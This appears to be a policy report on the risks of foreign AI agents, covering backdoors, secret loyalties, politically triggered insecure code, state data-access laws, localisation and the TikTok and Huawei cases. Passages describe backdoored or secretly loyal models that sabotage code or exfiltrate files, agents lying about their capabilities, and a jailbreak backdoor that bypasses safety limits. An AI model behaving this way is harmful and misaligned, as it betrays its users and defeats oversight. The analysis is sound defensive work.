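Anyone can exploit a model that is easy to hijack, including criminals and enemies of the developer's government. A state seeking secret access to foreign ministries would have little reason to leave the same opening for American intelligence, especially in a model that Chinese companies also use. A simpler explanation for the weakness is that the developer put less work into security, and the improvement in GLM-5.2 fits that explanation.

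*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, makes a similar argument about the September 2025 evaluation. Hartford points out that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor, spyware or any transfer of data from downloaded models, and attributes DeepSeek's poor resistance to misuse to a smaller budget for safety training. Hartford develops models with their safety refusals removed and is hardly neutral. Hartford is also wrong to complain that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss. But the central point holds. The tests measured how agents responded to attacks by outsiders, and could not show what DeepSeek intended.

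Dishonesty is poor evidence that an agent is loyal to a foreign government. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have lied about their own capabilities, but American models have the same traits, according to AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). A lie that served Beijing, rather than helping the agent finish its task, would be better evidence.

None of this makes a weak agent safe to use. Chinese intelligence officers can send a hijacking email to a ministry as easily as a criminal can, and a weak agent is easier to hijack. The same would be true of a weak American agent.

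### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne call an attack sabotage if it makes a model worse at its work, and subversion if it makes the model serve the attacker. They divide subversion into three kinds.

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about systematic ideological bias, a consistent political slant, because an evaluator can find it by asking a model many political questions. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An English-speaking tester could easily miss most of that bias. The Chinese-language figure may matter more for a ministry whose agent summarises Chinese-language sources.

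A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of a coding model that introduces subtle flaws when it recognises a US government project and a military drone that fails to engage a target with a particular marking. They judge basic backdoors technically feasible now. Backdoors are harder to find than a general bias because the model behaves normally until the condition occurs.

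In their classification, a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. The model would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations, make its own plans and adapt to avoid discovery. They considered this the most severe long-term threat, but thought the models available at the time lacked the necessary intelligence, agency and situational awareness. They expected that models might soon acquire these abilities, and models have become much more capable during 2026.

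The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne. It reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. Much of the disagreement comes from the paper's definition of secret loyalty, which covers any model whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure, whether or not the model can scheme. A model that quietly recommends one country's suppliers would qualify, but it would fall well short of the independent planner that Banerjee and Aarne have in mind.

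Someone other than a foreign state could also benefit. The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

People other than a model's developer can also corrupt it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and from outside the company, gave DeepSeek R1 a backdoor that let users bypass its safety limits. In their main scenario for a future attack, Chinese intelligence has compromised an American coding agent, which a ban on Chinese models would leave in use. A model's origin still affects the odds, because a foreign intelligence service has to break into an American developer or recruit someone there, while Beijing could simply give an order to a developer in China.

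A backdoored model running offline can't send files to anyone, but it can still write flawed code or a misleading summary. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is a problem for technical verification.

### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive prompts

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This behaviour looks at first like a backdoor.

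CrowdStrike's researchers prepared 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and encryption. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, which could include a type of client, a place or a group, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The client's identity had no bearing on the task, so it should not have changed how safely the program stored a password. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model from its published weights, which rules out interference by filters on DeepSeek's servers. Another AI model graded the code. On 85 answers that a human also graded, it was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable programs.

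R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt mentioned no client, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%; in absolute terms it is 8.2 percentage points. R1 wrote 250 programs for each variation (50 tasks, five times each), so 68 of the programs for the Tibetan system were vulnerable, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate.

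Twenty extra programs in one variation out of 121 could partly be luck, particularly as CrowdStrike chose which result to highlight. The wider pattern is more persuasive, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked for a web application for Uyghurs and found severe flaws every time. In one version, anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

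CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught R1 negative associations with certain groups. Those associations could then have affected its programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Alternatively, any model might write less secure code when the prompt mentions an unusual client. CrowdStrike's results can't rule this out, because it published baseline rates for two Western models but didn't report how the same political prompts affected the security of their code.

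The effect would make a poor weapon because it adds flaws unpredictably, leaves most of the code no worse than usual, and is triggered by words that a suspicious tester would be among the first to try. The motive hardly matters to an organisation of Tibetan exiles, which gets worse code either way. Uren (2025), writing for the American legal site Lawfare, discussed the finding alongside the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, under the heading "DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line".

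### An office, a software supplier and an electricity operator

The same hijacked or backdoored agent could do very different amounts of damage depending on where it works.

The worst plausible result in an office resembles the most elaborate task in CAISI's early experiments, in which the agent emailed the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand. At the trade ministry, an agent might send the negotiating position to the other side the night before talks and email phishing messages to other ministries from the official's account. Backups would restore deleted files, but the ministry could not undo the leak. A slanted agent, which might leave one unfavourable clause out of each summary for months, would be harder to notice. Officials would have no reason to suspect it if the summaries were otherwise good. Most of the damage would fall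 on the ministry and the people it corresponds with.

A software supplier passes its agent's mistakes on to its customers. If R1's increase of 8.2 percentage points in vulnerable code held across 1,000 unreviewed programs, the supplier would ship about 82 more vulnerable programs than usual. Even customers that ban foreign AI in their own offices would install them. In Banerjee and Aarne's far worse scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence corrupts the coding agent of a leading American company, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies spend nine months installing software with flaws that the attackers know how to find. When the developer discovers the problem, nobody can tell which code is safe, and much of it has to be rewritten.

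That scenario assumes that a handful of agents write nearly all American code and that reviewers miss the pattern for most of a year. A supplier that uses several models and has people check the code that handles logins and payments would probably suffer less. Even so, the supplier is a more attractive target than the ministry, because compromising it affects many institutions.

The harm an agent could do to an electricity operator depends mostly on whether it can send commands to equipment. An agent that only summarises maintenance reports could leak network diagrams and passwords, which would help someone prepare a later attack. One that can open circuit breakers or change protection settings could cut power to a district and perhaps damage a large transformer, which can take more than a year to replace. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single major component, so one misbehaving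 agent would probably cause only a local blackout. If many operators used the same product and it failed at all of them on the same day, the losses could exceed their reserves.

States can already attack such systems without anyone installing a foreign AI agent. Banerjee and Aarne cite Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems. The operator can prevent the most direct form of damage by any agent, whoever made it, by giving it read-only access and requiring a person to issue every command. A misleading summary from the agent could still persuade that person to issue the wrong command, so the engineers also need to see the original readings.

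## State access to company data and the limits of data localisation

The company behind a hosted agent can read its customers' files and change the service they depend on. A government that wants either done must get the company to cooperate, by legal order or pressure. China and the United States both have laws for this purpose, and American law expressly covers data stored abroad. Many governments have responded with data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. Localisation protects less than it seems to, because people elsewhere can still log in to the servers.

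### What Chinese law requires of companies

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with ...", in the translation quoted in Harrell's *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (2025). They must also keep secret what they learn about those efforts. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on organisations and citizens for the help they need, using the verb *yaoqiu*, which can mean "request" or "require" (National People's Congress, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic*, 2017). The legislature amended the law in April 2018 without changing either duty, and China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018) lists the amended version as valid.

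Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The agencies can ask for help without a judge's permission. The law requires them to respect human rights and lets people report abuses, but only to higher officials or supervisory bodies.

Two other laws deal with data more directly. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires police and state security agencies to follow "strict" approval procedures within the government when they need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which a large AI company could easily pay. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's approval, so a German court could not simply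 order a Beijing company to show what it had done with a German customer's files.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a category that includes almost any company with an online service, to give police and state security agencies technical support. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised some fines and added an article on AI but kept this duty. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) also requires internet providers to assist state security officers investigating espionage.

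A less famous rule may matter just as much for agents. Since 2021, companies have had 48 hours to report a newly discovered security flaw to China's industry ministry, and Harrell notes that they will almost certainly have to do so before they have fixed it. If a Chinese maker of agent software found a flaw that let attackers hijack its product, it would have to tell officials while foreign customers were still exposed. Officials could then pass the flaw to hackers without asking the company for anything more.

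### Whether Chinese law reaches data held abroad

None of these laws states plainly whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore must hand over a German user's files. In March 2023, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had never asked companies to provide data located abroad in violation of local law, and never would. Her statement does not rule out transfers that local law allows, such as a subsidiary sharing data with its parent under its own privacy policy.

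On the narrow reading, Chinese authorities can compel only what is inside China, and a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere is subject to the courts there. On the wide reading, the subsidiary's location makes little difference because the parent company is a Chinese organisation and its engineers are Chinese citizens. An agency can require them to instruct the subsidiary or fetch the data themselves. The National Intelligence Law gives the wide reading some support, since it allows the agencies to work abroad as well as in China.

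Many Western analysts think the law's exact wording matters less than the pressure officials can apply. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the duties "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw the law as a shift from defending China against foreign spies towards collecting intelligence. Such vague duties give a company few grounds to contest a request. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law largely put existing practice into writing, which would mean that companies were expected to help before the law required it. Harrell adds that Communist Party cells inside private companies may give officials an informal route. Chinese executives also know that displeasing the authorities can harm their business. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the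 payments company Ant two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public.

The argument about informal pressure is persuasive, but it applies more widely than its supporters usually want, because officials can pressure anyone who lives in China, including employees of foreign companies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that the laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence (NCSC, 2023). An American AI agent that engineers in Shanghai help to maintain therefore carries some of the same risk, which a ban based on ownership would not address.

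Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle with evidence. Chinese law now protects "work secrets" as well as state secrets, and the limits of this lower category are unclear, according to the Swedish study *Kinas underrättelselag* (NKK, 2025). A company that received a demand probably could not say so. Harrell searched a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found none in which Beijing had clearly relied on a big international Chinese technology company. Harrell suggests that Beijing may be holding back until Chinese products are too deeply embedded to remove, because those companies would lose their foreign markets if a case were proven. This is plausible, but the record would look the same if Beijing had no such plan.

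### What American law requires of companies

American law is much clearer about data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails it kept in Ireland. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce the data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are. Investigators normally need a warrant for the contents of emails and files, so they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They can get some account records with orders that are easier to obtain. A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand. The act gives it a specific ground for doing so if the customer is a foreigner abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, such as Britain.

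The CLOUD Act is mainly a tool for criminal investigations. For intelligence, the important power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the US government order American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Usually once a year, a special court approves the general rules for choosing targets and handling the collected data, but no judge approves individual targets. US intelligence agencies reported about 292,000 targets for 2024. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it. This account is based on the 2024 renewal, which ran for two years and widened the definition of the companies that must help.

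A hosted agent would probably fall under both laws, because both apply to companies that store or process data for customers over a network. Section 702 is also meant to collect material like the trade ministry's briefing. The act defines foreign intelligence to include information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs, which clearly covers another country's negotiating position.

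### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government can also use its power over a company to cut customers off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice and disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Public reports traced the order to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

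A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other applies where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers both uses unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over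 remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

Nobody obtained a customer's files through this order, so it differed from compelled access. But a ministry in an allied country would have lost its agent as completely as one in a hostile country, without notice and for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

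On the day of the second letter, another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step. Mayer Brown mentions no legal order behind the request. The US government therefore also puts informal pressure on technology companies, although this company felt free to disclose the request.

### Courts, remedies and European concern

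| Power | What it reaches | Who approves its use | What a foreign customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's intelligence and data security laws | Help from organisations and citizens, and data they hold; the reach over data stored abroad is disputed | Government agencies | Complain to Chinese officials, if the customer ever finds out |
| CLOUD Act (US) | Data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, in any country | A judge, for the contents of files and messages | Mostly rely on the provider to object in court |
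| Section 702 (US) | Communications of foreigners abroad, through US providers | A special court approves general rules, but not each target | Individuals in the European Union and some other places can complain to a US review body |
| The June 2026 export order (US) | Access to particular AI models | The Commerce Department | Sue in a US court, as one customer did |

The American system generally offers far more protection. Its courts are independent of the government, companies have fought orders in public, and the agencies publish yearly figures. But much of that protection is for Americans. The constitutional rule against unreasonable searches generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad, and the review body considers complaints about individuals' personal data, which doesn't help a ministry whose draft treaty has been taken.

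In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance, including under Section 702. The United States created the review body in response, and in 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that join the new arrangement protect personal data adequately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) listed 15 countries and territories with such a decision, including the United States but not China. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the decision on the United States in September 2025, and the French politician who had brought it appealed.

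In June 2025 Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs told a senator under oath that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data, stored on servers in the EU, would never go to the US government without French agreement. The director added that this had not happened. Harrell reports that a growing number of European officials and experts want to depend less on both Chinese and American technology, and he expected President Trump's threats against allies to add to this. In 2023 the EU considered limiting foreign ownership of some cloud providers. By mid-2024 it had dropped that plan in favour of labels and storage requirements, which leave an American owner subject to the CLOUD Act.

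### Data localisation in China and Russia

China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" collected in the country on servers there, and to get a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Other companies need an assessment to export any important data, or the personal information of more than a million people in a year (10,000 if the information is sensitive). Since 2024, exports of ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people have required no special procedure. These rules make it hard for a Chinese power company to use an agent hosted in California. They also apply to foreign companies operating in China. Harrell describes how Tesla had to pass a Chinese data security audit before officials could buy its cars.

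Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia since September 2015, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply. A stricter version of the law, in force since July 2025, forbids companies to use foreign databases when they first collect such data. Separate laws require telephone and internet companies to store the contents of communications for up to six months and make them available to the security services.

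By keeping data in Moscow, Russia's localisation rules make it harder for an American court to seize the server but easier for Russia's own security services to obtain the data. A foreign embassy or company in Moscow is therefore worse off under localisation than if it stored its files in its home country.

Storing data at home also does not stop a company from sending copies abroad. According to Anthropic, Moonshot did this when it forwarded its customers' requests to Claude.

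### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States long argued against localisation, and it still has no general law requiring companies to store data in the country. But since April 2025, a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has restricted deals that give certain foreigners access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. It names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies once a deal, or several deals with the same parties over twelve months, involves data on more than a set number of people.

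| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Other biological data of the same family, such as data on proteins | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | 1,000 US devices |
| Health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as an account login with a network address | 100,000 US persons |

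The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or stripped of names. It covers any amount of location data from listed government sites, and any amount of sensitive personal data that a seller markets as belonging to current or recent federal employees and contractors.

The rule prohibits some deals outright, such as selling bulk data to a Chinese company. It allows others, including contracts for services, if the American side follows security requirements set by the government's cybersecurity agency. The restrictions cover companies based in a country of concern and foreign companies at least half owned by them. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent is therefore covered, regardless of whose law binds it.

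A hosted Chinese agent could easily fall under this rule. The rule counts cloud computing as a service contract, and it counts even the ability to read or copy data as access. Suppose that an American clinic used Kimi Claw to sort its correspondence, and that the agent read messages about 41 new patients every working day. After 250 working days it would have seen health data on 10,250 people, and the clinic would be over the limit. An agent that answered an online shop's customers would have to handle many more people to reach the limit, but 401 new customers a day would bring the total to 100,250 over the same period. Their data would count as linked identifiers if it linked an email address to a network address or login, but not if it linked an email address only to a name.

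Once it exceeded a limit, the clinic would struggle to meet the security requirements, which are meant to stop the foreign company from seeing data it can read and link to particular people. Encryption does this for a company that only stores files, but a model needs readable text. The clinic could remove identifying details before anything left its network, though the agent would then be of little use for writing to patients. For this kind of data, the rule comes close to a ban on hosted agents from the six countries.

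If the clinic instead ran a DeepSeek model on rented American servers, no Chinese company would have access to the records and the rule would not apply. It also would not apply to an American assistant that runs a Chinese model on American servers. The Justice Department's rule therefore depends on who can access the data, whereas the House chairmen investigating American companies classify a model by who developed it.

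The rule leaves out most of what a ministry or defence contractor worries about. It covers personal data, so it excludes engineering drawings, source code and negotiating positions unless they contain enough personal data. It also exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors, so agencies have to rely on their own purchasing rules for that work.

### What the Irish regulator found about TikTok

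The fullest official examination of remote access from China concerns TikTok. Ireland's regulator leads on TikTok's compliance with EU privacy law because the company's main European base is in Dublin. It opened an inquiry in September 2021 and decided the case on 30 April 2025. For most of the inquiry, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China. It kept the data in Singapore and the United States, and employees of its parent group, ByteDance, accessed it from China. The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026) reports that their ability to do so was undisputed when TikTok's appeal came to court.

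TikTok's assessment acknowledged that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of EU standards. But TikTok argued that Chinese authorities could not lawfully compel anyone to provide data that was stored elsewhere and only viewed from China. The Data Protection Commission (2025) responded in its summary of the decision that remote access meant processing the data on computer systems in China. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* explains that TikTok had failed to address the possibility that the authorities would obtain data while it was temporarily on those systems.

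The regulator found that TikTok had not shown that the data received protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, and that until December 2022 the company had not properly told users about the transfers. It fined TikTok €485 million for the first infringement and €45 million for the second, a total of €530 million, and ordered it to stop the transfers within six months.

In April 2025, just before the decision, TikTok told the regulator that some European data had been stored on servers in China. It had discovered this in February and said it had since deleted the data. The storage location was the simplest fact in the case, yet the evidence about it had been wrong for years until the company corrected it. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025 and inspected TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

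TikTok appealed, which automatically suspended the fines but not the order to stop the transfers. The company told Ireland's High Court that compliance would cost billions of euros, while the regulator said that continued transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, the court let the transfers continue during the appeal (Mulcahy, 2025). The judge considered the harm to users' rights "far from certain", according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

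On 3 June 2026, the High Court's main ruling, *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026), upheld both findings but cancelled the order to stop the transfers and sent that question back to the regulator. *The TikTok Decision* (Arthur Cox, 2026) explains that the court cancelled the order because the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's newer safeguards, such as replacing users' names with codes, made no difference to the remedy. At the end of June, the regulator's chair said it was still considering what to do and that any new order could be appealed (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). The size of the fine was also unsettled in mid-July, when *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026)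 reported that the EU's highest court was due to give guidance on how to interpret the privacy law.

The court held that a company which sends data abroad must show that the data is adequately protected there, and that the regulator could find an infringement by pointing to a gap in the company's assessment, without examining Chinese law itself. It did not decide that China can seize European data, although people often cite the case as proof of this. TikTok says that it has never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data and has never given them any, and nothing in the findings contradicts this.

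The decision is useful for judging agents because it puts the burden of proof on the provider. A hosted agent's provider might keep a Berlin ministry's files in Frankfurt and let engineers in Hangzhou log in to fix faults. On the Irish regulator's reasoning, each login that displays personal data is a transfer to China, and the provider has to show that the data is safe there, without the ministry having to prove that anyone has misused it. EU privacy law protects only personal data, so the ministry would need to write the same condition into its contract to protect its other data.

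### Encryption keys and updates

Encrypted data can be stored in one country and readable only by people in another. Until 2018 Apple kept the keys to its Chinese users' iCloud accounts in the United States, so Chinese authorities who wanted the contents had to go through American courts. That year Apple moved the accounts to a state-owned company's data centre in Guizhou and began keeping the keys in China, so the authorities no longer needed to go through American courts. Conversely, if a provider in Beijing holds the keys to encrypted files in Frankfurt, its staff can read any copy that reaches them.

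Customer-held encryption keys protect files well only in storage, because the provider's server must decrypt any file that a hosted agent uses.

A foreign company can use software updates to get into a customer's systems even if it has no login or encryption keys. Harrell thinks encryption and third-party storage can reduce many of the data risks from Chinese software, but sees a high potential for harm when the maker keeps control of the program. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world and caused an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion in damage. That was an accident, but a company could also send a harmful update deliberately, and storing customers' data in a particular country would not prevent it.

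### What localisation protects in each arrangement

Storing data domestically gives limited protection when a foreign company hosts the agent. The rival state can't seize the servers, and domestic courts and inspectors can reach them. But the company can still read the data if its staff abroad can log in, hold the encryption keys or change the software. TikTok's Project Texas tried to block all these kinds of access to its American data, at great expense. Localisation also doesn't guarantee that the service keeps running, since the provider or its government can still switch it off.

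If an institution runs an open-weight model on its own machines, its data is already in the country, so a localisation law adds almost nothing. It is protected against compelled access because no foreign company is involved in running the model. A domestic cloud offers the same protection only if the cloud company is domestically owned as well as located in the country. If a German ministry runs a Chinese model on an American company's servers in Frankfurt, its files are beyond China's legal reach but within that of the United States. Domestic storage does not protect either setup against hijacking, backdoors or a malicious update to the agent software.

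Localisation makes the most difference for a domestic product built on a foreign model, because the vendor chooses where to send its customers' text. A rule that required processing at home and barred access from abroad would force a vendor such as Lindy to run DeepSeek's model on a domestic host instead of buying the cheaper service from China, so DeepSeek would receive none of the text. To check compliance, customers would need to know which model the product used and which company ran it.

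## Huawei and TikTok as tests of inspection and separation

Under data localisation, a foreign company's engineers can still get into a customer's systems by logging in or sending an update. Britain and the United States each spent years trying to control this access without banning the company involved. From 2010, British engineers with security clearances inspected the equipment that Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, sold to British telephone networks. From 2020, TikTok negotiated with the US government over a plan to separate its American business from ByteDance, its Chinese parent. Britain nevertheless ordered Huawei out of its 5G mobile networks in July 2020, and in April 2024 Congress told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the American market.

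### A Huawei laboratory with British security clearances

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, controlled its work. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre chose the products to examine and sponsored the staff's security clearances. Every permanent employee needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort while they waited for it, usually for six months, and in 2018 one of them failed the vetting and had to leave.

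An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, published a report on the centre every year from 2015. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole network designs that year. GCHQ wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building as secure enough to hold all the company's source code.

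A company that pays its own inspectors can put pressure on them, so the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. It found only minor problems, such as Huawei's late delivery in 2020 of six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested. The best evidence of the inspectors' independence is their reports, which contain some of the most damaging public criticism of Huawei's engineering.

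### Matching the inspected code to the installed code

Telephone equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Reading Huawei's source code could show the inspectors in Banbury what British networks were running only if the binaries installed there had been compiled from that same code.

Inspectors can check whether the installed binary matches the source code by compiling the code again and comparing the result with the binary. This works only if the manufacturer's build process gives the same result every time. A different compiler version, a changed setting or an automatically inserted date can alter the binary even if the source code is unchanged. An inspector who finds thousands of differences has to work out whether each one is harmless, and a hidden function could be among them.

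According to Capacity Media, a telecommunications trade publication, GCHQ wanted Huawei to use "repeatable builds" so that the centre could routinely show that the two binaries were equivalent. It also found that Huawei had too little control over the third-party software its products relied on for security. For eight product builds in 2020, Huawei supplied source code that the centre could match to the finished product. It promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. The centre had opened ten years earlier, and for most of that decade its inspectors could find flaws in the code they read but could not routinely show that British networks were running that code.

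### The Oversight Board's findings

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks. Two years later, the board's report for 2017–18 offered "only limited assurance" of this because problems with Huawei's engineering had exposed new risks.

In March 2019 the board reported further significant problems and "no material progress" on the earlier ones. It had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could carry out its own improvement plan. The law firm Skadden (2019) quotes the board's description of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (Caixin Global, 2019) reports that the board did not believe Chinese state interference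 had caused these defects.

Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. This overstated the report's findings, because the board had given its opinion only on the cause of the defects the centre had found, and the centre could not yet match most of the code it inspected to the code in use. A deliberately planted flaw can also look exactly like a programmer's mistake, and is easier to hide in badly organised code.

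The board again gave only limited assurance in its 2020 report. IT World Canada noted that the board, as usual, did not discuss whether Chinese law might force Huawei to help the intelligence agencies. This omission was sensible, since the engineers in Banbury had no special insight into what Chinese officials might demand. But even a perfect inspection result would therefore have left the main political objection to Huawei unanswered.

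The board's 2021 report found that Huawei had become good at fixing whatever the centre pointed out. It had fixed every vulnerability reported in 2020 and rewritten some of the code behind critical flaws in its fixed-line products. Many circuit boards in British networks used an old operating system that its maker had stopped routinely supporting. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the network operators had upgraded or replaced 52% of these boards and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to deal with. But the inspectors kept finding new problems like those Huawei had fixed, and the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software, which the centre had been unable to improve in a decade.

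### Why Britain ordered removal

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using Huawei equipment in less sensitive parts of their networks, up to a 35% limit, with the centre's inspections as one of the conditions. On 14 July it reversed this decision. Operators could buy no new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of the year, and they had until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

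In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a foreign firm. In May 2020 it extended the controls to chips that factories anywhere in the world made to Huawei's designs with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign products around other chips. GCHQ feared that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of these products, according to the 2021 report, and advised operators to stop buying them. The centre's knowledge of Huawei's equipment would have been much less useful for products with unfamiliar chips from suppliers that GCHQ might know nothing about.

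The sanctions also affected the inspectors directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List too. In November 2020 Huawei and GCHQ transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, because that was the only way to keep it running.

American officials had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei for more than a year, so the technical explanation may be incomplete. It is still plausible, and it shows how much an inspection programme depends on events outside the laboratory. A third country had changed the product's supply chain, so the inspectors' evidence about the old products no longer covered the new ones, even though the inspectors hadn't found a backdoor in July 2020 and Huawei's engineering was no worse than in January.

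### The cost and progress of removal

The British government estimated in 2020 that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. In October 2022 it made its advice legally binding on 35 operators. BT, the largest, missed an end-of-2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core of its network because some older mobile services still depended on it. Operators now have about a year left to finish removing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

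The United States never had an inspection centre like the one in Banbury. Its largest mobile companies had bought almost nothing from Huawei, so the cost of removing the equipment fell mainly on small rural carriers. Congress ordered the removal in 2020 and set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, so it could at first pay carriers less than 40% of those costs. Many said they could not finish the work with that funding. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024.

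### Evidence that anyone misused Huawei's equipment

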